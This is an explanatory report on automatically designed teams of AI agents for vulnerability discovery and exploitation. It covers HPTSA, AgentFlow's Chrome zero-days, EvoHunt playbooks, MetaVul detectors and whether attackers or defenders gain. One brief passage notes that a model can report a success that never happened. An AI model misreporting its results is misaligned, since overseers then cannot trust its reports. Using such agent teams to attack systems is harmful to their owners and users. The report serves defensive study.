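# Automatically designed teams of AI agents that find software vulnerabilities, and what they mean for cyberattack and defence

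## Software vulnerabilities, AI agents and the harness that connects them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to make it do what its owner forbids, such as handing over other people's records or running a stranger's code. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of such flaws, gained 48,244 entries in 2025, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026), and about 31% of security breaches now start with such a flaw. For decades, specialists found these flaws with specialised tools. Language models now do part of this work as agents that read code, run programs and react to the results, sometimes in teams. Engineers designed the early teams by hand, but newer systems design them automatically. One such system is AgentFlow, which Aktagon's *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability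 Discovery* (2026) summarises. Whoever runs such a team can repair the flaws it finds or abuse them. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, who built one of the early teams, left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more (*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

### The life of a flaw

In an invented example, a small company sells a program that hospitals use to share X-ray images. In January 2023 one of its programmers writes a routine for opening image files and leaves out a safety check. The program ships and works, and nobody notices the omission. The flaw is already a zero-day, meaning that no fix exists because the maker does not know about it.

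In March 2025 a security researcher reads the code and suspects that the check is missing. She may be wrong, so she builds a proof of concept, a demonstration in a test environment that the flaw is real. Hers is a damaged file that crashes a copy of the program on her own machine. She then tells the company privately and promises to publish only after a fix or a deadline. This is called coordinated disclosure. The company has to triage her report, which means deciding whether it is real, whether somebody else has already sent it, and how urgent it is. Now that the company knows about the flaw, it is strictly speaking no longer a zero-day, but every hospital is still as exposed as it was the week before.

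The company releases a fix in June, with a public notice and a CVE number. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning that it is publicly known and has a fix that many users have yet to install. One hospital installs the fix within days. Another waits until November because its staff must first test the update with their scanners. For those five months, anyone can read about the flaw that is still in that hospital's systems and use the fix to find where the faulty code was. If a criminal had noticed the missing check in 2024, the hospitals would have had no notice or fix.

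Software flaws can last for years. With the help of agents, Bajaj and colleagues found one in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, that lasted from January 2022 to March 2026. Another, in Apple's macOS, shipped in September 2023 and lasted until March 2026.

Finding a flaw, writing an exploit and carrying out an attack are separate jobs. The researcher in the example only found a flaw and proved it existed. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to achieve an effect, such as reading a patient's file. An attack uses exploits, stolen passwords or anything else that works against somebody's live system, and the attacker must also move around inside it and avoid detection. Being good at one of these jobs does not guarantee being good at the next. In the Linux case, the agent worked out the cause of a crash in several hours without manual help, but while writing the exploit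 it was stuck on the kernel's built-in protections for two days, until a human expert supplied the missing idea.

There is a similar gap between writing an exploit and carrying out an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model completed 80% of a set of exercises in emulated computer networks, which were tidier than real ones and not hardened against intruders. The same model solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, an outside test of long, multi-stage operations. Irregular, the firm behind CyScenarioBench, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that a later OpenAI model had an average success rate of 59% on the same test. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6, released between these two models, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but that this advantage for defenders might narrow.

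### How people found flaws before agents

The oldest method is the human audit, in which an expert reads the code. A good auditor knows what the program is supposed to do and so can notice a missing permission check, which is hard for a tool that only looks for known mistakes. But auditors are scarce. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines, and few people are qualified to check it for subtle errors.

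Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool may trace where data from an outsider can travel inside the program, or match the code against patterns that have caused problems before. Static analysis raises false alarms because it covers some behaviour that cannot occur when the program runs.

Fuzzing runs a program on masses of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further. The method scales well, and Google has fuzzed the Linux kernel continuously since 2016. Yet it missed the four-year-old Linux flaw, partly because this kind of fuzzer stops putting effort into code that yields nothing new. Fuzzers have even more trouble with logic flaws, such as showing one customer another customer's bills, because the program doesn't crash.

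A fuzzer also needs a fuzz harness, a piece of code that feeds test inputs to one component of the program. Someone must write each harness, which takes knowledge of how the component works. Bajaj and colleagues observe that projects have too few harnesses as a result.

Researchers tried to automate more of this work well before agents existed. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest for programs that found and patched flaws on their own. Others trained neural networks to predict which functions were vulnerable, but these networks only ranked or labelled the functions and didn't test whether the predictions were right. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the competing systems relied much more on language models and found 18 zero-days in open-source software.

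### What an agent is, and what the harness does

A language model on its own answers a request in one pass. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system in which a language model plans, calls tools, acts on something outside itself, observes the result and adapts. When searching for vulnerabilities, the model might read a file, guess that a check is missing, request a test, read the output and revise its guess. It may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

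The model contributes only text to that loop. Something else has to run the test, pass back the output, trim the history when it grows too long and decide when to stop. That something is the harness, the program around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the relation as a sum:

Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the phrase in its title to February 2026. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, offers a stricter definition with four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools through which the model can perceive and change its surroundings; active management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. The last condition is important for security work because a model can report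 a success that never happened, and a harness can check the claim by rerunning the proof of concept with ordinary code.

This definition doesn't require a particular model or number of agents, and one model in a loop is enough. When there are several agents, the harness also sets their roles, which agents send messages to which others, and what happens after a failure. A test score therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same model may score differently with a different harness.

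The word "harness" can be confusing because it has several meanings. Macedo traces it from a draught horse's tack to the test harness of software engineering, then to the evaluation harness that runs a model through a benchmark, and finally to the agent harness. The fuzz harness belongs to the older testing tradition. When Bajaj and colleagues write that agents can generate harnesses for an entire codebase, they mean fuzz harnesses, but the agents that write them run inside agent harnesses. This report therefore always writes "fuzz harness" in full and uses "harness" alone for the program around the model.

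### Why use several agents, and what it costs

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and vulnerability work quickly fills that window with code, logs and failed attempts. Bajaj and colleagues hit this limit when working on firmware, the software built into devices. They gave each agent its own speciality, such as Bluetooth or satellite positioning, so that it kept only what it needed for its own hypotheses.

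Mixed tasks cause a related difficulty. Zhu and colleagues report that once a single agent has begun to pursue one type of flaw, it has trouble switching to another. In a team, a supervisor can decide when to switch, while each specialist works on one type of flaw. A team can also search in parallel, whereas a single agent follows one lead at a time. Aktagon lists this among the reasons AgentFlow uses several agents.

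*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), however, describes a drawback of teams, which it calls a coordination tax. A lone agent keeps everything it has seen in one record, while members of a team must compress what they know into messages, which loses detail and uses computation. To measure the effect, the researchers compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, across six benchmarks and three families of models, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The largest improvement over a lone agent was 80.8%, by a team with a central coordinator on a financial analysis task that splits into parts. The largest decline was 70.0%, by a team of independent agents on a planning task in which every step constrains the next.

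Teams of agents also amplified errors, by a factor of 17.2 when the agents worked independently and 4.4 when a coordinator checked their results before combining them. Adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent already solved more than 45% of a task set.

The 45% line is a rough guide at best, because none of the six benchmarks was about security and the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted explains only a little over a third of the variation. The contrast between divisible and sequential work probably applies to security too. A search through a large codebase divides naturally by file or by type of flaw, while turning one flaw into a working exploit looks more like the planning task, where each step depends on the last.

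*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that earlier studies blame the limits of large teams on redundant output and a lack of diversity, as well as on coordination. Ten agents with the same model and similar instructions may well find the same thing ten times. Shahriar and colleagues add that as teams grow, it becomes harder to trace a team's behaviour to any one member.

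### HPTSA, a team built by hand

The clearest early example of such a team is HPTSA ("hierarchical planning and task-specific agents"). Zhu and colleagues at the University of Illinois first posted the work in 2024 and ran the system mainly on GPT-4. A planning agent explored a website and decided which kinds of flaw to look for and where. It passed instructions to a manager, which chose among six specialist agents, read their results and could run them again with more detailed instructions. Four of the specialists each covered one class of web vulnerability, a fifth used an existing scanner and the last was a generalist. The researchers chose the specialities themselves and collected reading material for the agents by hand.

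The researchers tested the team on 14 flaws in open-source web software, reproduced in a sandbox, an isolated copy that no real user depended on. The flaws had already been published, but they were newer than GPT-4's training data, and the researchers withheld their descriptions from the agents. This made the test a fair imitation of searching without a hint, though the team did not discover any previously unknown flaws. The paper's title uses the term "zero-day", which *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on a later security agent, points out usually means a flaw unknown to the public.

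HPTSA exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, or about six of the 14, and succeeded in 18% of single attempts. Existing vulnerability scanners exploited none, and neither did MetaGPT, a general-purpose team of agents. A single GPT-4 agent that also lacked descriptions of the flaws is a more informative comparison. HPTSA's success rate was 4.3 times that agent's per attempt but only 2.0 times within five attempts, so a single agent could make up some of the difference by trying again. With only 14 flaws, exploiting one more or one fewer would change the five-attempt score by seven percentage points.

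The structure did matter, though. When the researchers kept the specialists but called them at random, the success rate per attempt fell to one-thirteenth. Replacing the specialists with a single generic agent roughly halved the rate, as did removing the reading material.

Later systems have far exceeded these results. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark of 40 critical web flaws from much the same group, tested three agent frameworks on GPT-4o, including an improved version of the HPTSA team. Without descriptions of the flaws, the best success rate was 13% within five attempts. In February 2026 OpenAI reported a success rate of 90% per attempt for GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of the 40 tasks, also without descriptions or access to the source code. The flaws date from 2024, so the newer model may have seen some of them in training, but that is unlikely to explain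 the whole improvement. Team design has also advanced. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) separates discovery from exploitation and gives its agents a long-term memory, and Shahriar and colleagues put its exploitation success rate at over 60%.

However, a stronger model did not automatically improve an existing team. When Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 in HPTSA with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, the success rate fell slightly, to 16% per attempt and 36% within five attempts. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the documents it was given without adapting them to the target website. These documents had roughly doubled GPT-4's success rate per attempt, but they hindered o3, and an engineer would have had to redesign the team around the new model.

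## How published systems design a harness automatically

Redesigning a team by hand for every new model is slow. Harness synthesis automates the work by searching for a better harness while leaving the model's weights unchanged. Three systems from 2026 apply this kind of search to security. AgentFlow (April) searches over the design of a whole team. EvoHunt (June) keeps the harness fixed and rewrites the audit procedure that the agent follows. MetaVul (October) improves the harness of a single detector, whose only task is to distinguish flawed code from its repaired version.

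### The loop behind harness synthesis

All three systems run the same kind of cycle. The search starts with a design that may be crude or even empty. A fixed model works with that design on a set of cases, and a program or another model scores the results. A language model then reads the records of the runs, guesses what went wrong and writes a changed design, which is then run and scored. The search keeps the better versions and stops when it runs out of budget or stops improving.

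Call the fixed model M, the cases D, the harness H and the score S. The search then looks for

H* = argmax_H S(M, H, D)

which means the harness that gives the highest score when the model and the cases stay the same. In EvoHunt the harness stays the same too, and the written procedure takes the place of H.

Designing a harness is similar to training a neural network, but in training, calculus can be used to work out which way to adjust each weight. A harness consists of words and code, and no comparable method shows which sentence to rewrite. The search instead relies on a language model to guess what to change, based on the feedback it receives.

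Suppose one agent reads code and marks suspicious places, and another agent tests them. The team finds nothing in ten programs and scores zero. The first agent may have marked the wrong places, or it may have marked the right ones but left something the tester needed out of its messages. These failures need different repairs but produce the same score. A search that uses only the score has to try changes blindly, whereas a log of which code the tester reached would show which failure had occurred.

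According to *Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026), a digest of new research, earlier optimisers graded designs on an overall pass rate, and each changed only part of a design. OPRO and DSPy tuned the instructions and tools of a single agent, while AFlow changed the order in which agents call each other but not their instructions.

### Searching over a whole team

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) built AgentFlow to search over everything at once. They write each harness as a short program in a language that they designed for the purpose. The program describes a graph in which the nodes are agents and the links carry messages or trigger retries. The search can change five parts of it:

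- the agents and their roles
- the communication graph, which determines who passes results to whom
- the message formats, including the instructions that each agent receives
- the tool assignments, which determine what each agent may run
- the coordination rules, such as whether agents work in turn or in parallel

Because one program holds all five, a single edit can add an agent, connect it to the others, write its instructions and restrict its tools. Many such edits would produce a team that cannot run, for instance because an agent waits for a message that no agent sends. AgentFlow therefore checks every proposal before running the team. Each input mentioned in an agent's instructions must have a source, each link must carry something the receiving agent uses, and each agent must be reachable from the start. About 20% of the proposals in one test failed this check.

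The system runs, scores and diagnoses each surviving proposal, and the diagnosis shapes the next proposal. In the diagnosis step, a model reads the pass or fail result along with the target program's output, coverage data that record which lines of code ran, and reports from sanitizers, which are tools that watch a running program for memory errors. In the invented case above, coverage data would show whether the tester had reached the marked code.

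*Daily Scholar Papers Report* points out two limits of the design. The same model writes the proposals, makes the diagnoses and plays every agent on the team, so the search can only be as good as that model's reasoning. The team also stays fixed while it works, so it cannot create a new specialist when it finds something unexpected.

(The unrelated *AgentFlow* (2026), published in July, presents a static-analysis tool for the source code of agent programs. It shares only the name.)

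### What the benchmark score measures

Liu, Shou and colleagues tested AgentFlow on real software and on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. With the model fixed as Claude Opus 4.6, the benchmark score rose from 35.2% to 84.3%, the highest on the public leaderboard at the time. The tasks cover general computer work, so this score does not measure how well the team finds vulnerabilities, although the website Wizwand titles its list of results *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17*.

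Aktagon attributes most of the rise, 28.8 points, to the first five steps, which repaired tools and coordination. Specialist agents and retry rules added 15.8 points over the next four steps. The last 4.5 points came at step 12, from a design in which agents work in parallel and then merge their results.

The starting score was unusually low, though. *Designing Self-evolving Coding Agents for Terminal-Bench 2.0* reports 65.9% for a plain agent in a simple loop, with the same model and the same number of tasks. More than half of AgentFlow's gain therefore only brought it up to the level of a plain agent, and it finished about 18 points above that level. Its lead over the best competitor was smaller, at two or three tasks out of 89. That competitor, ForgeCode, is a hand-built harness that also ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 81.4%.

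Newer models soon scored about as well as AgentFlow without any such search. By June 2026, Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard listed two standard coding harnesses at about 83%, one with GPT-5.5 and the other with Claude 5 Fable. Those results come from a revised version of the benchmark, so the comparison is rough. Some of AgentFlow's gain may also be a fit to the benchmark's 89 tasks, because the search scored its proposals on those tasks and the published accounts mention no held-out ones.

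The researchers tested which kinds of change mattered by running ablations, in which they repeated the search with one kind switched off.

| Search | Final score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All changes allowed | 84.3% | – |
| No changes to the team's structure | 76.4% | 7.9 points |
| No changes to tools | 71.9% | 12.4 points |
| No changes to instructions | 51.8% | 32.5 points |

The losses add up to 52.8 points, more than the whole rise of 49.1, so the contributions overlap and one cannot read them as shares of the total. Their order is still clear enough. Rewriting the instructions mattered four times as much as restructuring the team, even though AgentFlow differs from earlier optimisers because it can do both together. Structure may matter more in a search through a large codebase, but the ablations cover only the general benchmark.

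### Ten flaws in Chrome

For the test on real software, the researchers ran the same search on Google's Chrome browser and replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model whose developer cannot withdraw it. There is no list of Chrome's undiscovered flaws to check results against, so they scored each design by the number of distinct crashes the sanitizers recorded.

The work produced ten zero-days, all of which Google accepted through its reward programme for Chrome vulnerabilities. *Daily Scholar Papers Report* lists six with CVE numbers and four whose reports were still open in April 2026. This is in some ways stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the flaws were new, so the model cannot have memorised them from its training data, and because Google, an outside party with good reason to reject bad reports, confirmed them.

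The abstract by Liu, Shou and colleagues describes two of the ten flaws as "Critical sandbox-escape vulnerabilities", but the public record supports that description for only one. Chrome runs code from web pages in a sandbox, a walled-off area meant to keep an intruder who takes over a page from reaching the rest of the computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6297* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives Chrome's rating for that flaw as critical and mentions a potential sandbox escape. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5280 chromium-browser* (2026) gives the rating of the other flaw as high, one level lower, and describes an attacker running code inside the sandbox.

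It is also unclear how much the automatic design contributed. The published accounts of the Chrome work do not mention a comparison harness, and they do not give the cost per flaw or the number of failed searches. A fair comparison would give Kimi K2.5 the same computing budget in a plain loop, or in a team designed by an engineer, and count the flaws it found. The Chrome result shows that an automatically designed team, running on a model that anyone can download, can find serious flaws in heavily tested software, but it does not show that the search over designs was necessary.

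### Evolving only the written procedure

EvoHunt answers a narrower question more cleanly, because it changes only the playbook, a written audit procedure. The model stays the same, and so does the harness, which is either OpenAI's Codex or the open-source OpenCode. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* that many audits fail because of the agent's method. An agent may understand the relevant code and still spend its time in the wrong part of the program, or stop before it has proved anything. The playbook addresses such failures with guidance on matters such as how to divide up an audit, what to know about each class of flaw, and what evidence a report needs.

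The playbook starts empty. An audit agent examines a program that has a known flaw, without access to the flaw's public advisory. An evaluator compares the agent's findings with the advisory and reports what went wrong. A reviser then edits the playbook. Its task is to draw general lessons from the failures without recording project names or details of particular flaws.

After each edit, the old and new playbooks both run on the next batch, which contains up to ten new cases and some older ones that guard against forgetting. The winner becomes the base for the next edit. A new version therefore cannot win just by fitting the failures that prompted it. The researchers wrote the basic instructions for the three agents by hand, but the agents wrote the playbooks. After 38 accepted revisions, the playbook that GPT-5.4 developed had 1,616 lines, and the one from the open-weight model GLM-5.1 had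 2,177.

The cases come from GitHub's public database of security advisories. The researchers used 813 advisories from 2023 to 2025 for training and 371 from January to April 2026 for testing. All concern flaws of high or critical severity that an auditor can reproduce on a local machine. Splitting the advisories by date imitates real use, in which an auditor learns from old flaws and looks for later ones. The separation is incomplete because about a quarter of the test repositories also appear in the training set, with different flaws.

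A finding counts as a match only if it identifies the same component and root cause as the advisory. For the stricter measure, an end-to-end exploit, the agent must also demonstrate the full harm on a local copy, for example by reading data it has no permission to read. The table gives both counts for the 371 held-out cases.

| Model | Playbook | Matches | End-to-end exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | none | 6 (1.6%) | 4 (1.1%) |
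| GPT-5.4 | its own | 23 (6.2%) | 23 (6.2%) |
| GLM-5.1 | none | 36 (9.7%) | 18 (4.9%) |
| GLM-5.1 | its own | 42 (11.3%) | 31 (8.4%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | none | 9 (2.4%) | 8 (2.2%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | from GPT-5.4 | 19 (5.1%) | 17 (4.6%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | from GLM-5.1 | 24 (6.5%) | 15 (4.0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | none | 4 (1.1%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | from GPT-5.4 | 7 (1.9%) | 3 (0.8%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | from GLM-5.1 | 17 (4.6%) | 7 (1.9%) |

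The playbook raised GPT-5.4's number of exploits from 4 to 23. Nothing else changed between the two runs, so this is fairly direct evidence that a written procedure can improve an agent. GLM-5.1 gained proportionally less, from 18 to 31, because it already did well without a playbook. OpenAI's commercial scanner, Codex Security, made 34 matches on the same cases and demonstrated 13 exploits.

The playbook from GPT-5.4 narrowed the agent's search and required proof, and every match the model made with it came with a working exploit. To check for false alarms, three of the researchers reviewed a sample of serious findings that matched no advisory. Without the playbook, 29.4% of the sampled findings from GPT-5.4 were false. With it, none of the 25 sampled were false, although with so small a sample the true rate could still be around one in ten. The playbook from GLM-5.1 directed the agent to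 keep looking after each discovery. It produced more findings and more matches, but about 45% of the sampled findings were false, the same as without the playbook.

The low percentages in the table understate what the agents found, because each case has one designated flaw and a real flaw anywhere else in the program counts as a miss. GLM-5.1 with its playbook reported 370 serious findings that matched no advisory. If the sample is typical, roughly 200 of those were real, though some may be duplicates. EvoHunt also led to 28 confirmed reports of vulnerabilities in 18 open-source projects. Sixteen of these were denial-of-service flaws, which let an outsider crash or stall a program, and none of the 28 was rated critical.

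### Passing a playbook to a smaller model

A playbook is plain text, so a different model can read it. Wang and colleagues gave both playbooks to two smaller open-weight models from the Qwen family. Each model also received a short supplement, adapted to that model's mistakes through a similar cycle of testing and revision that left the playbooks unchanged.

The best results came with the playbook from GLM-5.1. The match rate rose from 2.4% to 6.5% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 1.1% to 4.6% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Some of these matches came without a working demonstration, and the improvement in exploits was smaller. Qwen3.6-27B went from 8 exploits to 15 with GLM-5.1's playbook and 17 with GPT-5.4's. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from 4 to 7 with GLM-5.1's playbook but fell to 3 with GPT-5.4's. Differences of three or four cases out of 371 could easily be chance.

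Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much each playbook leaves to the model's judgement. GPT-5.4's version relies on the agent to decide which parts of a program deserve attention and when to stop, which a strong model can do. GLM-5.1's version spells out the steps, so a weaker model can follow it without having to make those decisions well. Written guidance can be moved between models, but it does not suit them all equally. This fits the HPTSA result, in which GPT-4's reading material hindered o3.

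Several things limit how far EvoHunt's results generalise. The researchers developed each playbook only once because of the cost, and another run might have turned out better or worse. GPT-5.4 judged all the results, including its own, although people checked the judgements for consistency and reviewed a sample in depth. The playbooks also did harm in about 2–7% of cases, where the agent found the designated flaw without a playbook but missed it with one, probably because the procedure steered it away from something simple.

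### Telling a flaw from its fix

False alarms like those in EvoHunt waste the time of the people who have to check the flagged code. *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tests for them with pairs of functions, which are short, self-contained pieces of a program. One function in each pair contains a known vulnerability, and the other is the repaired version, which may differ by a single line.

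Their main measure is pairwise accuracy. For N pairs, let v_i be the vulnerable function in pair i and p_i the patched one, and let f equal 1 when the detector flags a function and 0 when it does not. Then

PairAcc = (1/N) × (number of pairs with f(v_i) = 1 and f(p_i) = 0)

so a pair counts only if the detector flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one.

In a test of four pairs, or eight functions, a detector that flags every function catches all the vulnerabilities and has an ordinary accuracy of 50%. Its pairwise accuracy is zero, because it flags the fixed functions too. A second detector classifies two pairs correctly, flags both functions in the third pair and clears both in the fourth. It gets six of the eight functions right, so its ordinary accuracy is 75%, but its pairwise accuracy is 50%. Flipping a coin for each function would give an average pairwise accuracy of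 25%.

In MetaVul, a detector agent checks functions for vulnerabilities and an optimizer agent rewrites the harness, a small Python file that prepares each function for the model and reads the verdict from its reply. The detector sees only one function and the current harness, with no memory of earlier functions and no access to the correct answers. In the runs with Claude Code, the detector had no tools, so this harness would not meet Macedo's stricter definition. The optimizer can read earlier harnesses, their scores and every verdict alongside the correct answer, and it uses them to write the next version.

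The search ran on 202 pairs of functions written in C or C++. The researchers then froze the results and tested them on 430 held-out pairs from PrimeVul, a dataset of real flaws and fixes from 141 open-source projects. They had already removed five PrimeVul pairs that also appeared in the search data. They ran the whole procedure with four models, starting from the same harness each time.

| Model used in the search | Gain on the 202 search pairs | Gain on the 430 held-out pairs |
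|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 21.3 points | 11.9 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.8 points | 25.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.3 points | 8.4 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.4 points | 5.6 points |

All four gains persisted on the held-out pairs, but three shrank, two of them by more than half, as one would expect if the search had partly fitted its own data. The harnesses also helped models that were not used in the search. The largest of these gains was for Claude Opus 5, whose pairwise accuracy rose by 14.7 points with a harness moved from Claude Opus 4.6. The others were 8.4 points for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 7.9 for GLM-4.7 Flash and 4.7 for GPT-OSS-120B.

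These figures are somewhat inflated because, for each held-out test, the researchers reported the best of the harnesses that the search had kept, and that harness may have scored best partly by luck. Each search kept between one and five harnesses that no other harness beat on both pairwise accuracy and the ability to explain a flaw. The search with GLM-5.3 kept only one, so its held-out gain of 5.6 points doesn't have this problem. Luck in choosing among five harnesses is also very unlikely to produce a gain of 25.8 points.

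The absolute scores are still low. Claude Opus 5's pairwise accuracy rose by a factor of 1.7, to roughly 36%. With GPT-4o, an older model that allows comparison with earlier work, the chosen harness judged 103 of 435 pairs correctly, up from 74 for the starting harness. The chosen harness is a single detector, yet it beat the best earlier system in the comparison, a team of agents that debate a verdict as if in court, which got 81 pairs right. Random guessing would have got about 109. Detectors can do worse than chance on this measure because the two functions in a pair look so alike that a model tends to give both the same verdict.

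Part of the improvement came from flagging fewer functions. On the 430 held-out pairs, the GPT-4o harness wrongly flagged 33% of patched functions, down from 54%, but it also caught only 43% of vulnerable functions, down from 57%. That trade may suit a maintainer who already has too many reports, but not someone who needs to find every flaw in a critical program. The test also leaves out the rest of the program, and Ceka and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since whether a function is dangerous often depends on what other code passes to it.

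### How the three searches differ

Only AgentFlow searches over a team's structure. It can change how agents are connected and which tools they have. MetaVul always has one detector. EvoHunt's harness is fixed, but its playbooks can still influence how a team works because they can include instructions for helper agents and advice on when to use them. However, the playbooks can only use what the harness already offers.

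AgentFlow and EvoHunt search whole programs for flaws, so their agents have to choose where to look. MetaVul's detector does not make that choice. Its results apply to the later job of sorting suspicious code from harmless code, and a good score would not imply that the same model could find a flaw in Chrome.

The systems also learn from different kinds of data. EvoHunt and MetaVul both need cases with known answers, which limits them to the kinds of flaws that people have already found and documented. AgentFlow's search on Chrome needed only a count of crashes, so it can run on a program in which nobody has yet found a flaw. But that count leaves out logic flaws and any others that do not cause a crash.

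AgentFlow's search covers more of the harness than EvoHunt's or MetaVul's, and its results on Chrome are the most striking. It also has the weakest controls, so those results do not show what a simpler harness would have found. EvoHunt and MetaVul measure the effect of their changes against an unchanged baseline on held-out cases. The three systems share no test set, so their percentages cannot be used to rank them. EvoHunt's match rate of 11.3% means that an agent found one particular flaw somewhere in a whole repository in about one case out of nine, which is much harder than judging a function that somebody else has picked out.

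## Three views of what this automation does to cyber risk

AgentFlow's team of agents found ten flaws in Chrome that Google could then repair, but a criminal with the same team could have kept them secret. Scholars use the term offence-defence balance when they discuss whether attackers or defenders gain more from such tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military studies, where it compares how much each side must invest to win. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research by an international group of experts, describes the balance as uncertain for AI and says the outcome depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards.

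Some writers expect attackers to gain most, because a shortage of skill was holding them back. Others expect defenders to gain most, because only they can repair the software. A third view is that harness design changes little for either side, because stronger models depend less on the harness and intruders already have easier ways to break in.

### The case that attackers gain

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026). They imagine an attacker who wants money, knows the technology and lacks mainly staff. With harness synthesis added, the argument runs as follows:

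1. Skilled labour was the scarce input that limited attacks.
2. Agents now do part of that labour, and harness synthesis does part of the work of the engineer who would otherwise design their team.
3. The finished team can run on an open-weight model, which its developer cannot supervise or withdraw.
4. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw and can afford many failures.
5. So more people can attack more targets, and attackers gain.

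Zhuo and colleagues write about agents in general, so the part about harness synthesis extends their reasoning. The extension fits because HPTSA needed researchers who knew which specialists to create, whereas AgentFlow's search made such choices itself, using an open-weight model on Chrome.

The point about labour is economic. Until recently, an attacker could aim months of expert work at a few valuable targets or aim generic tools at thousands. A small clinic with an unusual booking system was fairly safe from a tailored attack because it was not worth an expert's time. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, brings in V when it succeeds and costs c, then it pays on average when

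p × V > c

Suppose a successful attack on the clinic would bring in $2,000 and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. An attempt is then worth $20 on average. An expert whose time costs $500 per attempt would lose money, while an agent that costs $5 per attempt would be profitable. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to raise V as well, because an agent can read through a victim's files and work out what is valuable.

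Security researcher Sean Heelan reaches a similar conclusion from experiments in which agents wrote exploits. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, he calls a task industrialised when the only limit on it is the number of tokens (units of model text) an organisation can use. jmason (2026) quotes his advice to assume that a group's limit will soon be its "token throughput over time, and not the number of hackers they employ". Heelan presents this as a scenario to prepare for and says that nothing is certain.

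Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argue that older automated attacks repeat one method on every machine, so a single patch or detection rule can stop them all. Agents that adapt to each target would take that advantage away from defenders. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that Google has already seen attackers use teams of agents.

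The premise about open-weight models has some direct support. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), Niels Provos, a veteran security engineer, describes building a team of agents by hand and running it on several models. When he ran the same team on the open-weight GLM 5.1, it found an eighteen-year-old flaw in a widely used library. However, GLM 5.1 ran on its developer's own servers, and a smaller model he tried could not do the work at all. An attacker who wants complete independence from outside providers therefore still needs substantial hardware. Provos grants that "Orchestration cuts both ways," but he wants more defenders to have such tools.

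The argument depends mostly on the claim that skilled labour was the main limit. If attackers are short of something else, such as ways to stay unnoticed, then making flaws easier to find helps them less. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes this objection in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. In his view, offence requires creativity and deception, which AI is bad at, while defence requires fast and accurate detection, which it is good at. Automation would then make attacks more efficient but not more effective. His example is an OpenAI model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face but made so many rapid attempts that the company's own agents detected it almost at once.

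The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) makes the same objection more generally. A defender must fix every flaw to guarantee security, but an attacker must usually complete several actions, each of which the defender could detect. If an attack takes ten steps and the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each, the attacker gets through unnoticed about 35% of the time. At 20% per step, that falls to about 11%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, who are also very worried about attackers, want governments and companies to put detection first for this reason.

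The objection is strong for spying on a well-guarded ministry but much weaker for attacking the clinic. Maschmeyer mainly considers states that pursue a particular target for a particular purpose and may lose the whole operation if they are caught. The attacker Zhuo and colleagues describe does not care which victims pay and can move on when one notices. Organisations also take about 241 days on average to identify and contain a breach, according to Bajaj and colleagues. Maschmeyer agrees that small and medium-sized companies are the most attractive targets for attackers with AI. The case that attackers gain is therefore most convincing for small, poorly monitored organisations.

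### The case that defenders gain

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, states the opposite view most boldly. The main claim of its post *The zero-days are numbered* is that defenders can now win "decisively", a claim that Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) attributes to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer. The post reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release after a search with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected partners.

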